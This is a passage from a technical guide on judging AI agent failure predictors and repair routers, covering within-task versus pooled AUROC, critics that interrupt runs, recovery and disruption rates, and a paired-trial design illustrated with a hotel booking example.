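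The share of runs flagged can stay the same even when the diagnoser misses more failures. At a failure rate of 5%, the diagnoser with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 14% of runs. Suppose the agent then develops a new kind of failure in another 5% of runs, and the diagnoser can't tell these from successes. It still flags 10% of them, so the flagged share stays at 14%, although failures have doubled and recall has fallen from 90% to 50%. People would notice the change if they read a random sample of 100 unflagged runs, because they would find about six failures, when previously they would usually have found one or none.

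## Whether a high score detects failing runs or only hard tasks

Some diagnosers return a probability of failure while the agent is still working, so that the harness can stop or restart the run early. Researchers usually score these predictors by AUROC on runs of many different tasks. A predictor can get a high AUROC without using any information from the run, by giving higher probabilities to tasks that usually fail.

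In the Lisbon booking, such a predictor would correctly flag the request as risky, because requests with ambiguous dates often go wrong. But it would also flag an attempt that had read the date correctly.

### Two Django tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two Django issues. One agent attempted each issue ten times, fixing the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that gave every run its issue's past failure rate would score each run on the easy issue 0.1 and each run on the hard issue 0.9. AUROC compares each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones, for a total of 100 comparisons.

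| Failed run | Successful run | Comparisons | Which run scores higher | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard issue | Easy issue | 9 × 9 = 81 | The failed run | 81 |
| Easy issue | Hard issue | 1 × 1 = 1 | The successful run | 0 |
| Easy issue | Easy issue | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard issue | Hard issue | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |

The total is 90 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within each issue, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

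The overall figure, called pooled AUROC, is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within + (1 − w) × AUROC across

The "within" part compares runs of the same task by the same model, and the "across" part compares runs that differ in task, model or both. The weight w is the share of all comparisons that belong to the "within" part. In the example, w is 18 ÷ 100 = 0.18, the AUROC within issues is 0.50, and the AUROC across issues is 81 ÷ 82 = 0.988, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

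The weight w shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows. With 250 issues of each kind and ten runs per issue, only 4,500 of 6.25 million comparisons are within an issue, or 0.07%. If a predictor also ranked each issue's runs perfectly, with no other change, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004. If the agent attempts each task only once, w is zero because there are no within-task comparisons.

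A small w does not prove that a predictor relies on task difficulty. A predictor that recognised every failing run would score 1 both within and across tasks. Telling whether a predictor detects failing runs or only hard tasks requires calculating the within-task score separately.

### What predictors detect early in a run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed public collections in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In every collection, more than 99.93% of the comparisons were across model–task pairs. Most of the evidence about predictors that read the trajectory came from three of the collections.

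| Source of the runs | Runs | Tasks | Past failure rate, pooled | Trajectory predictor, pooled | Trajectory predictor, within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 0.945 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-rebench, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 0.974 | 0.660 to 0.672 | 0.494 to 0.501 |
| LiveClawBench, 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 0.894 | 0.732 to 0.752 | 0.498 to 0.542 |

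(The SWE-agent predictor saw five turns. The SWE-rebench ranges cover two to twenty turns.)

A task's past failure rate uses no information from the current run, yet it has by far the best pooled score in every row. Calculating it requires earlier attempts at the same task, which an operator often lacks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from only the issue text and the repository name, pooled AUROC fell to 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench.

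Task descriptions can support better predictions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted which agents would solve unseen SWE-bench Verified issues with an AUROC of 0.841, using the issue, the repository, the tests and the reference solution. With the problem statement alone, they reached 0.786. But part of both scores comes from knowing how strong each agent is, since predicting from each agent's average success rate on other tasks scores 0.718. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, found a similar result across 17 benchmarks, where assuming that every task was equally hard gave 0.715. When a test set mixes agents, a predictor can raise its pooled AUROC by recognising strong agents as well as easy tasks.

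Published monitors did little better within tasks. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.94 for a monitor that turns runs into a map of states. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the monitor and got an AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. The rebuilt monitor's within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507.

They also ran EarlyEval, which Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed to make benchmarks cheaper by ending runs whose outcome seems clear. On SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Within tasks, it stayed near chance, between 0.45 and 0.52, through the first five steps. This is a serious problem for anyone who would use the predictor to stop a customer's booking, but it matters less for EarlyEval's own purpose, because an estimate of an agent's overall success rate can legitimately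 use task difficulty.

A model's internal activations might contain signs of failure that are absent from its text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of small agents in a crafting game and a simulated shop. The probes predicted failure from the first round of interaction. In the best case, stopping the runs predicted to fail cut generated tokens by 60%, with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs.

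Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost no signal that separated failing from successful runs of the same task. They tested probes on 500 coding tasks that two open models had each attempted ten times, and the average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The same activations identified the repository almost perfectly. The sample for the second model was large enough to make a true AUROC above about 0.55 unlikely, but the study could have missed a weaker signal.

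These results don't refute those of Ruan and colleagues, who used different agents and tasks. They didn't train their probes on the test tasks, but a probe's scores can still reflect how hard a new task is. They ran each task four or eight times, so comparing runs of the same task in their data could settle whether the probes detect failing runs or only hard tasks.

Research on mathematical reasoning suggests that scores may fall sharply when attempts are compared only with others at the same task. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) closely reconstructed a published probe that reads a model's activations after four tokens. The reconstruction scored 0.849 on attempts pooled across problems but 0.496 on attempts at the same problem. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure of the model's certainty scored 0.80 across questions and 0.58 among attempts at the same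 question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports a sharp fall within questions. Some signal about the individual attempt remained in Bulut's data, mostly in three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of those, the failed attempts were far shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

### Later steps and weaker agents

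Failing runs become easier to recognise as they go on, at least for some agents. Among the 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise is not caused by short runs dropping out. On SWE-rebench, where the agent used a stronger model, within-task AUROC stayed near 0.50 even after twenty turns.

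Agent strength seems to explain part of that difference. Across the 17 LiveClawBench models, within-task AUROC was lower for more capable models (correlation −0.66), at 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Each model has only about 60 within-task comparisons on average, so the individual figures are rough, but the same pattern appears in SWE-agent, where the ten-turn score fell from 0.636 for the smallest Llama model to 0.569 for the largest. A plausible reason is that weak agents fail visibly, by looping or repeating errors, while strong agents fail in runs that look competent. An early monitor will therefore probably become less useful when a team switches its agent to a better model.

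A finished run clearly contains some information about that particular attempt. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score finished coding runs. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts at each issue raised the share of issues solved from 51.6% to 62.0%. All 32 attempts concern the same issue, so knowing its difficulty can't help with the choice. Two early versions of the scoring model improved this selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but their pooled AUROCs differed by 0.095. Pooled AUROC was therefore a poor guide to how well they chose between attempts.

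*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents doing web research and answering expert-level questions to state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other uncertainty measure exceeded an average AUROC of 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. The researchers attribute the late rise to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which makes early confidence irrelevant to the final answer. Confidence was more informative midway through command-line tasks, at 0.66 to 0.78, perhaps because an agent can't undo changes to files as easily as it can drop a search. All these figures pool easy and hard tasks, so some of the 0.85 may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

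The halfway point of a run is also unknown until the run ends, so measuring progress as a share of the finished run gives the predictor information about the run's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the automata monitor scored 0.63 at the 25% mark, but only 0.57 at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run. A predictor using only final length scored 0.61. In a fair test, the predictor would make its predictions after fixed numbers of steps, such as 5, 10 and 20.

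Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, designed a monitor around these difficulties. It gives no alarms in the first 20 steps, and it was trained partly to rank successful runs above failed runs of the same issue. With the alarm threshold set to stop about 5% of successful runs, the monitor caught 30.5% of failures by one of the agents. A version that could read the issue but not the agent's recent steps caught 22.8%. The recent steps evidently helped, but the monitor achieved most of its recall without them.

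### How accurate a monitor must be before stopping pays

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to test whether predictions would help an agent solve more tasks with a fixed number of tokens. With 2 million tokens, the agent solved 53 of 500 coding tasks when it worked through them in rotation. It solved 162 when it favoured tasks that another model had often solved and that used few tokens, and 173 under a policy based on the true success rates, supplied in advance.

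Stopping runs early did not increase the number of tasks solved. On 250 tasks attempted by a different model, a policy that used the automata monitor to stop runs at turn five solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose its tasks well. Adding the monitor to the better policy reduced the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, depending on the budget, but none of these reductions was statistically clear.

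The researchers then simulated monitors of known accuracy. On those 250 tasks, early stopping increased the number of solved tasks once within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. If a monitor made more of its errors on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. The early monitors the researchers measured reached 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did with 25 million.

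Those thresholds depend on the goal. The replay counts solved tasks, so a policy can do well by skipping the hard ones, but a travel company can't ignore every customer with a complicated booking. Stopping a run before it makes a wrong payment may be worthwhile even if it saves no tokens. The advantage over taking tasks in rotation is also somewhat inflated, because the better policy was also given the average number of tokens each task used, calculated from the same runs as the replay. An operator facing new tasks would have to estimate that number.

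### Hard issue, weak model or bad run

A run can fail because the task is too hard for most models, because this model is weak, or because this attempt went badly. Shi and Assunção (2026) point out in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that the first cause calls for stopping or asking a person, the second for switching to a stronger model, and the third for trying again. They propose a test for each kind of system that is supposed to help.

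To test whether a predictor detects failing runs or only hard tasks, researchers can compare it with scores that ignore what the agent did. Shi and Assunção used runs in which seven models each attempted 500 software issues once. At step 20, the share of 16 other models that had failed the same issue predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while the study's two main trajectory predictors reached 0.62 and 0.63.

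They also compared different models' runs of the same issue, which removes the effect of difficulty but not of model ability. The model's identity alone scored 0.72, while the predictors scored 0.60 and 0.61. When the weaker model had failed and the stronger one had succeeded, the predictors ranked the runs correctly about 68% of the time. When the stronger model had failed, they did so only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The predictors had apparently learned to recognise weak models from their style of work. Adding a predictor's score to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably change pooled AUROC.

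That null result covers fairly simple predictors. Most relied on word frequencies, and none were given the issue text. A better predictor might detect more, but it would still be sensible to require the same comparison.

In this study, 86.8% of tasks were solved by at least one model in the group, and 76.8% by the best single model. Such a gap is the usual argument for building a router, but it can arise by chance. Suppose model A solves any issue 70% of the time and model B 60% of the time. Running both would solve 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% of issues, but running A twice would solve 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%, so the gain comes from having a second attempt.

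Shi and Assunção therefore recommend comparing the gap with simulations in which the models rank in the same order on every issue, and then testing the router on new runs. The simulated gaps were about as large as the real one. Their own router, which used the issue text, beat the best single model by 0.41 percentage points, with an interval from −1.83 to 2.85. In older data with repeated runs, the weaker of two models did consistently better on only about 15 of 522 issues.

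The test of an alarm is how often the action it triggers fixes the failure, compared with other actions that use the same number of attempts. In the repeated runs, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue, so retrying could fix many failures. But an alarm that mostly detects hard issues would trigger retries where they are least likely to work.

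It is less certain whether existing alarms detect failing runs or only hard tasks. Shi and Assunção did not retry any runs themselves, but they cite a finding by Wang, Lyu and colleagues that restarting from scratch after an alarm raised an agent's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Restarting rescued about 20% of the runs that were really failing but lost about 28% of the runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake, and the two effects nearly cancelled. The small net gain is therefore as much a result of false alarms as of hard issues. An accurate critic can also do harm by interrupting runs that would have succeeded.

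### What each kind of signal can support

A predictor that recognises only hard tasks is still useful if the decision concerns the task.

| Decision | What the prediction must distinguish |
|---|---|
| Which tasks to attempt first on a fixed budget | Easy tasks from hard ones |
| Whether to start with a stronger model or a person | Easy tasks from hard ones |
| Whether to stop the current run | Failing runs from successful runs of the same task |
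| Which of several finished attempts to deliver | Failing runs from successful runs of the same task |
| Whether to retry | Both, because the attempt must have failed and the task must be solvable |

For example, if bookings with ambiguous dates often fail, the harness can ask every customer who gives an ambiguous date to confirm it before it searches, which requires no run-level signal. Sending hard tasks to a stronger model is also reasonable, although in Shi and Assunção's data, 64 of the 500 issues were not solved by any of the seven models, and those issues accounted for 45% of all failures.

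### Repeated runs in the validation set

To validate a monitor that stops or restarts runs, a team needs several attempts at each task by the same model in the same harness, including both successes and failures. Labeling one run from each of many tasks is usually better for estimating a failure rate or a diagnoser's precision.

Tasks with both outcomes are harder to collect than they sound. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both outcomes is

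1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 18% with two attempts, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Many tasks are far more predictable than that. When two models attempted 500 coding tasks ten times each, 41% of the tasks had both outcomes for one model and 35% for the other. At those rates, collecting 100 tasks with both outcomes would have taken roughly 2,500 to 2,900 runs.

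The balance of outcomes also affects precision. If the monitor's scores carry no information, the standard error of within-task AUROC is

√(Σ PN(P + N + 1) ÷ 12) ÷ Σ PN

where P and N are the numbers of failed and successful runs of each task, and the sums cover all tasks. With 100 tasks that each have five failures and five successes, the standard error is 0.019. With one failure and nine successes per task it is 0.032, so a score of 0.55 could easily be chance. Tasks with balanced outcomes also count for more in the usual average, since five failures and five successes give 25 comparisons while one and nine give only nine. Reporting the plain average over tasks as well would show whether a few balanced tasks dominate the result.

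The team's wider validation set should still include tasks where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. These tasks don't affect within-task AUROC, but the monitor will have to score them in operation, and a false alarm on an easy task does as much harm as any other. The repeated attempts have to come from a test environment, because a real customer makes the Lisbon booking only once.

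## Whether acting on a diagnosis improves results

Interventions rescue some runs but cause others to fail, so measuring their effect requires results with and without them on the same tasks, including tasks the agent handles well on its own.

### Recoveries and disruptions

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) sorts such results into a two-by-two table. In one round, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B answered 100 HotPotQA questions, each of which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent then answered them again with a critic, a model that predicts during the run whether the agent will fail. When the critic predicted failure, the harness undid the agent's latest action and let it try again.

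| | Failed with the critic | Succeeded with the critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed alone | 35 | 7 | 42 |
| Succeeded alone | 11 | 47 | 58 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

There were 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, for a net loss of four questions. Three rates describe the table. The failure rate without intervention, p, is 42 ÷ 100 = 0.42. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failures that became successes, 7 ÷ 42 = 0.167. The disruption rate, d, is the share of successes that became failures, 11 ÷ 58 = 0.190. Recoveries add p × r to the success rate and disruptions subtract (1 − p) × d:

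change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d = 0.42 × 0.167 − 0.58 × 0.190 = −0.04

The intervention breaks even when p × r = (1 − p) × d. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (r + d) = d, so

break-even failure rate = d ÷ (r + d) = 0.190 ÷ 0.357 = 0.53

If r and d stayed the same, this intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time.

In the data used to estimate r and d, the failure rate p exceeds the break-even threshold exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions, so the break-even test adds no information beyond those two counts. The threshold is useful only for predicting the result at a different failure rate, and r and d may also change when the failure rate does.

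Chance also contributes to both rates. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task and the intervention does nothing. A second run will still turn 60% of the failures into successes and 40% of the successes into failures. The net change is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0, which is correct, but the recovery rate alone would make the intervention look excellent.

The diagnoser's accuracy affects both r and d. If unflagged runs are left alone, r is recall multiplied by the share of flagged failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of wrongly flagged runs that it ruins. In the restart experiment by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, those shares were about 20% and 28%. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, r would be 0.18 and d would be 0.028, so restarting flagged runs would raise the overall success rate if the agent failed more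 than 13% of the time. With the same recall and a false-alarm rate of 60%, the agent would have to fail more than 48% of the time for restarting to help.

### A critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on 7,636 steps from runs with known outcomes. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. They then let it intervene up to three times per run while three agents worked on HotPotQA, GAIA and ALFWorld. Each intervention either undid the latest action or kept it and added a warning that the run might fail. They tested both types of intervention with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for a total of four variants.

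| Agent | HotPotQA, 100 tasks: alone, with critic | GAIA, 30 tasks: alone, with critic | ALFWorld, 202 tasks: alone, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, 49.7 to 54.7% | 18.9%, 8.9 to 14.5% | 5.8%, 6.9 to 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, 66.7 to 70.3% | 34.4%, 23.3 to 31.1% | 14.7%, 13.4 to 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, 34.7 to 38.5% | 46.7%, 12.2 to 16.7% | 16.1%, 15.3 to 16.6% |

(The ranges cover the four variants.)

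No variant improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. Even with the least harmful variant, MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA. Many of its runs used up their steps before giving an answer, and the share without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Other runs abandoned a correct answer. For example, the Qwen agent working alone immediately gave the right Cantonese slang term for Westerners, "gweilo". With the critic, it reconsidered its answer through three interventions and then answered in Chinese characters, which did not match the expected English spelling.

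The one notable gain was on ALFWorld, where warnings raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% (p = 0.014). This was the best of four variants, and a standard correction for that selection would raise the p-value to about 0.056.

The critic was much less selective in use than its AUROC of 0.94 suggests. With MiniMax, it intervened an average of 2.7 times per task, out of a maximum of three, so it must have interrupted at least 90% of tasks, even though MiniMax alone solved 64% of HotPotQA. In the Qwen round tabulated above, the critic intervened three times in 78 of the 100 runs, but only 42 runs would have failed without intervention. At least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded were therefore interrupted three times. The AUROC also pools steps from different tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

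The Qwen agent solved 57% of HotPotQA with no interventions, 51% with the critic at its usual cut-off, and 54% with the critic at the best of six cut-offs. It solved 49% when the harness undid its actions at random, as often as the critic would have. The experiment is good evidence that frequent interruptions do harm, but weaker evidence about what an accurate, selective critic would do.

Even a perfect critic would have had limited value here. It would never interrupt a successful run, so d would be 0 and the gain would be p × r, which Vasudev and colleagues estimate at 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would gain 7 to 11 points. Perfect choice is also unattainable, but this second gain measures how often a plain rerun succeeds after a failure. For the Qwen agent, the interventions did worse than a rerun even on runs that would otherwise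 have failed, recovering about 18% of them (7.7 of 43 points) compared with about 26% (11.0 of 43).

### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, estimating p, r and d, and deploying only if p is comfortably above the break-even rate. They tried this on ALFWorld with the Qwen agent. The pilot gave p ≈ 0.89, r ≈ 0.12 and d ≈ 0.56:

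break-even failure rate = 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82

expected change = 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047

The agent failed more often than the break-even rate, so the pilot predicted a gain of nearly 5 points. On all 202 tasks, undoing actions raised success by 2.1 points with the original probabilities and 1.1 points with the recalibrated ones, both less than half the predicted gain.

The pilot was too small to predict much more than that. Its rates are consistent with 50 tasks run three times each, with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions among the 150 pairs. An intervention with no effect would produce a split at least that favourable about 11% of the time, and more often if repeated runs of a task tend to agree. The estimate of d is based on only 16 successful runs, and its Wilson interval is 33% to 77%. A pilot of this size would probably detect a loss like MiniMax's, but not reliably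 a gain of a few points.

The results also depended on when the critic could act. On HotPotQA, every disruption occurred in a run that the agent alone would have finished correctly in its first two steps. Blocking interventions until after step 5 raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 51% to 53%. A similar rule hurt performance on ALFWorld, where undoing steps late in a run left the agent with a 4.3% success rate, compared with 5.8% alone. A team therefore needs a new pilot when it moves an intervention to different tasks.

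The study has other limits. It used only 30 tasks from GAIA and ran all three agents in the same harness. The paper also explains differences between agents with counts of recoveries and disruptions that don't fit its success rates. For MiniMax, it reports 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would have left the success rate almost unchanged.

Neither intervention used a diagnosis, which is the most important limit. The warning told the agent that its action might lead to failure, without naming an error or a correction. When the agent's own model wrote a more specific explanation, the Qwen agent's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, and the MiniMax agent's score fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Systems that match the repair to the kind of failure have had better results.

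### Matching the repair to the failure

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, repair agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their diagnoser names the first faulty step and assigns one of four categories, each with its own repair:

- If the answer is right but badly formatted, the system rewrites it.
- If the agent had the evidence but reasoned badly, the system redoes the reasoning from the faulty step.
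- If a sensible search returned the wrong documents, the system rewords the search and retrieves more.
- If the search itself was misguided, the system makes a new plan and continues from there.

Repairs succeeded for 22.1% of failures after a correct diagnosis and 10.5% after a wrong one. A diagnosis counted as correct if its category matched a label from a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, and no human labels were used. The gap may also exaggerate the value of a correct diagnosis, because failures that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair.

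A second experiment removes that problem by changing only the route. Jiao and colleagues repaired the 587 misdiagnosed failures again, this time following the larger model's labels. The repair rate rose from 17.2% to 19.8%, a gain of 2.6 points rather than the 11.6 in the first comparison. Jiao and colleagues do not explain why the wrong route succeeded more often here than in that comparison. About 62% of the misdiagnoses confused the two search categories, whose repairs are similar. Correcting the route helped more where the repairs differ more, such as for reasoning errors, where the repair rate rose from 33.3% to 39.0%.

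With Qwen3-8B and three kinds of search agent, the whole system also repaired more failures (19.8 to 22.5%) than rerunning from scratch (9.8 to 16.6%). Part of that advantage would disappear in operation, because the diagnoser receives the correct answer, which an operator doesn't have. The formatting repair also produces at least ten versions of the answer and counts as successful if any version matches. Jiao and colleagues repaired only known failures, so their results contain no disruptions.

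Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, measured both recoveries and disruptions. Their system diagnoses failures of a telephone company's support agent by choosing among five prepared replacements for parts of the agent's setup, such as a prompt or the written support procedure. It learned the replacements' effects from 5,280 training runs in which the researchers applied them in different orders and recorded whether the agent succeeded.

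The test used 114 new tasks. The agent had originally failed 83 of them and solved 31. In the detector-only control, the system still learned to recognise failures, but it did not learn what each replacement does.

| Policy | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with no change | 12.0% | 26.9% | 28.7% |
| Detector-only control | 4.4% | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| A language model reads the run and picks a replacement | 35.7% | 19.4% | 48.0% |
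| DAAF | 62.7% | 3.2% | 71.9% |

(The disruption rate for the rerun and the overall success of the control follow from the other published figures.)

Recognising failures did not help without knowing what to change. The control did worse than a plain rerun, while DAAF raised success by 44.7 points over the original runs. The first row also shows how much of a disruption rate can be due to chance, since rerunning the 31 solved tasks produced failures 27% of the time.

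DAAF's gain may not have come from diagnosing individual runs. In training, replacing only the support procedure changed the outcome in 52% of trials, while each of the other four replacements did so in about 1%. The new procedure may be better for most tasks, which would explain why DAAF turned far fewer successes into failures than a plain rerun did. Yuan and colleagues report no control that always replaces the procedure. If such a control did as well as DAAF, the company could update the procedure once instead of diagnosing each failure.

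Another fixed change did help. Adding one particular prompt replacement after every DAAF repair raised the recovery rate to 81.5%, with a disruption rate of 2.2%. A rule chosen in advance from the training runs recovered another 19% of the failures without further diagnosis.

### Choosing when to escalate

A router can also learn which action works without identifying the cause of the failure. *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies programming problems that a cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano, has failed. Given the problem and the error output, the router either has the cheap model revise its code, has it start over with a new plan, or escalates to the more expensive GPT-5.4. He and colleagues tried all three actions on past failures and trained the router to predict the cheapest one that had worked.

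| Policy | Failures solved | Average cost per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Always revise | 27.5% | 0.12 cents |
| Always start over | 45.3% | 0.16 cents |
| Always escalate | 68.6% | 0.72 cents |
| Router, low budget | 71.7% | 0.26 cents |
| Router, no budget limit | 81.7% | 0.55 cents |

The router beat always escalating because 28% of the failures could be solved only by the cheap model. With a limited budget, it solved slightly more failures than always escalating, at 35% of the cost. General-purpose models prompted to choose among the same three actions did much worse. The best solved 45.3%, the same as always starting over, so a judge can interpret an error message correctly and still choose an action that doesn't fix it.

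The test set seems to include only failures that at least one of the three actions could solve. About half of the original problems needed no recovery, and about 30% could not be solved by any of the actions, so these made up roughly 60% of failures. Across all failures, the router would have solved about 33%, compared with about 27% for always escalating. In operation, the router would also spend money on failures that none of the actions can solve, and it has no option to stop or ask a person.

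The size of the router's advantage is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same router solves only 70.0% of the same test set, barely more than always escalating does. In a smaller test with Gemini models, always escalating solved more failures than the router (82.1% versus 79.5%), but the router cost about a fifth as much. The evidence that this router reduces cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that it solves more failures.

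Some of the router's skill may come from recognising the type of problem. Its input includes each problem's source, difficulty and topic, and in one source the cheap model was enough for most failures. In a lighter version of the training, removing this information lowered the share of problems solved from 69.7% to 65.6%. Using this information is legitimate, but a company's tasks rarely come with such labels.

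### When a correct diagnosis does not help

An agent may still fail after being told what it did wrong. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 270 failed runs by agents that operate computers or act in simulated homes. Two annotators labelled each failure independently, and a final human review resolved their disagreements. The researchers then restarted each task just before the labelled error and told the new agent the mistake's location and type. Across five models, the agents succeeded in 30.9% of attempts. Adding the evidence for the diagnosis and an explanation of how the error had spread raised this to 31.9%.

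Two cases show what went wrong in the rest. In one, the task was to move a plum, and the new agent read in the diagnosis that its predecessor had wrongly chosen a plate. It moved the plate again and stopped. In the other, the diagnosis was that the first agent kept trying to pick up a can in the wrong place. The new agent found the can but made a new error, putting it in a drawer when the task required the counter.

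The main comparison has no group of agents restarted at the same point without a diagnosis. Some of the 30.9% would have succeeded anyway, so it is unknown how much naming the error helped. The small gain from a fuller diagnosis was also uneven, with a gain of 2.5 points on failures that required looking at the screen or scene to diagnose and a loss of 0.6 points on the others.

A repair can also fail because the team tested it on the wrong model. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took 60 failed ALFWorld runs by an agent using Qwen2.5-7B and considered about 18 possible repairs for each run, each replacing one action. They scored a repair by how much it raised the chance of success compared with repeating the original action. When they chose repairs by having the 7B agent continue five times from each, the chosen repairs raised its success rate by 82 points on continuations held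 out for scoring. When they used continuations by the larger Qwen2.5-14B to choose instead, the chosen repairs raised the 7B agent's success rate by 25 points less.

In one run, going to the fridge was the best repair for both models, but at different steps. The 7B agent needed it at step 0, while the 14B model could succeed from step 0 without help and gained most from the repair at step 20. A stronger model often doesn't need the repair that a weaker one does, so the repair looks worthless when tested on the stronger model.

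That explains only part of the loss. In 41 of the 60 runs, the 14B model also had less than an even chance of success without the 7B agent's best repair, and its choices still lost 17 points. Testing twenty continuations with the 14B model was about as useful as testing one with the 7B agent.

Updating the agent creates the same mismatch. Liao and Liang fine-tuned the 7B agent on repairs it had verified, then let the new versions choose repairs for the original, which lowered the original's performance by 55 to 60 points. More often, a team would apply the old agent's repairs to the new one. In that direction, 73 to 82% of the places where the old agent had needed a repair no longer needed one. A team that keeps a library of repairs should retest it after each update, since a repair that helped the old agent may only interrupt the new one.

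The effect varies with the task. In a simulated shop, choosing with the 14B model lowered the reward by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The step also matters more than the action. When Liao and Liang fixed the step in ALFWorld, other models agreed with the 7B agent on the best action in 86 to 90% of cases, because one action was usually best for all the models. All the deployed agents had at most 8 billion parameters, so the losses could be larger or smaller for current systems. Where a team can restore its environment, testing with the deployed agent takes few attempts, since three continuations per repair did nearly as well as five.

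### A paired trial of the router

These results are a reason to test the complete router, which is the diagnoser plus the rule that turns its output into an action. The following design compares every policy on the same runs.

1. Draw tasks at random from those the agent will meet, including easy ones. Fix the diagnoser's prompt, its cut-off and the routing rule before the trial starts.
2. Run the deployed agent in a test environment that the team can save and restore. Each time the diagnoser first flags a run, save the state.
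3. From that state, let the agent continue unchanged in one copy and apply the router's action in another. In further copies, rerun the task from the start with no diagnosis, and escalate it to the strongest available model or to a person.
4. Give every policy the same limits on steps and attempts, and record what each one costs.
5. Grade the results with a check that neither the agent nor the diagnoser can see.
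6. Count recoveries and disruptions against the unchanged runs, and resample by task to get an interval for the net change.

Runs that the diagnoser never flags have the same result under every policy, so the team needs to execute them only once, but they still count in the total. If the diagnoser reads only finished runs, continuing unchanged means keeping the original result.

The plain rerun shows how much of the benefit comes from having a second attempt. Always escalating shows whether choosing among actions is worthwhile. A third control can isolate the effect of the diagnosis by shuffling the diagnoses among the flagged runs, so that each run gets a repair meant for another. If the shuffled repairs work as well as the correctly matched ones, the diagnoses contribute nothing to the choice of repair. A team with one very common repair should also test applying it every time, a control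 that the DAAF study did not include.

Suppose the hotel agent completes 320 of 400 test bookings correctly, and the diagnoser flags 100 of the 400, 60 of which are real failures.

| Action on the 100 flagged bookings | Recoveries | Disruptions | Correct bookings out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| Rerun every one | 18 | 6 | 332 |
| Escalate every one | 30 | 3 | 347 |
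| Follow the router | 27 | 5 | 342 |

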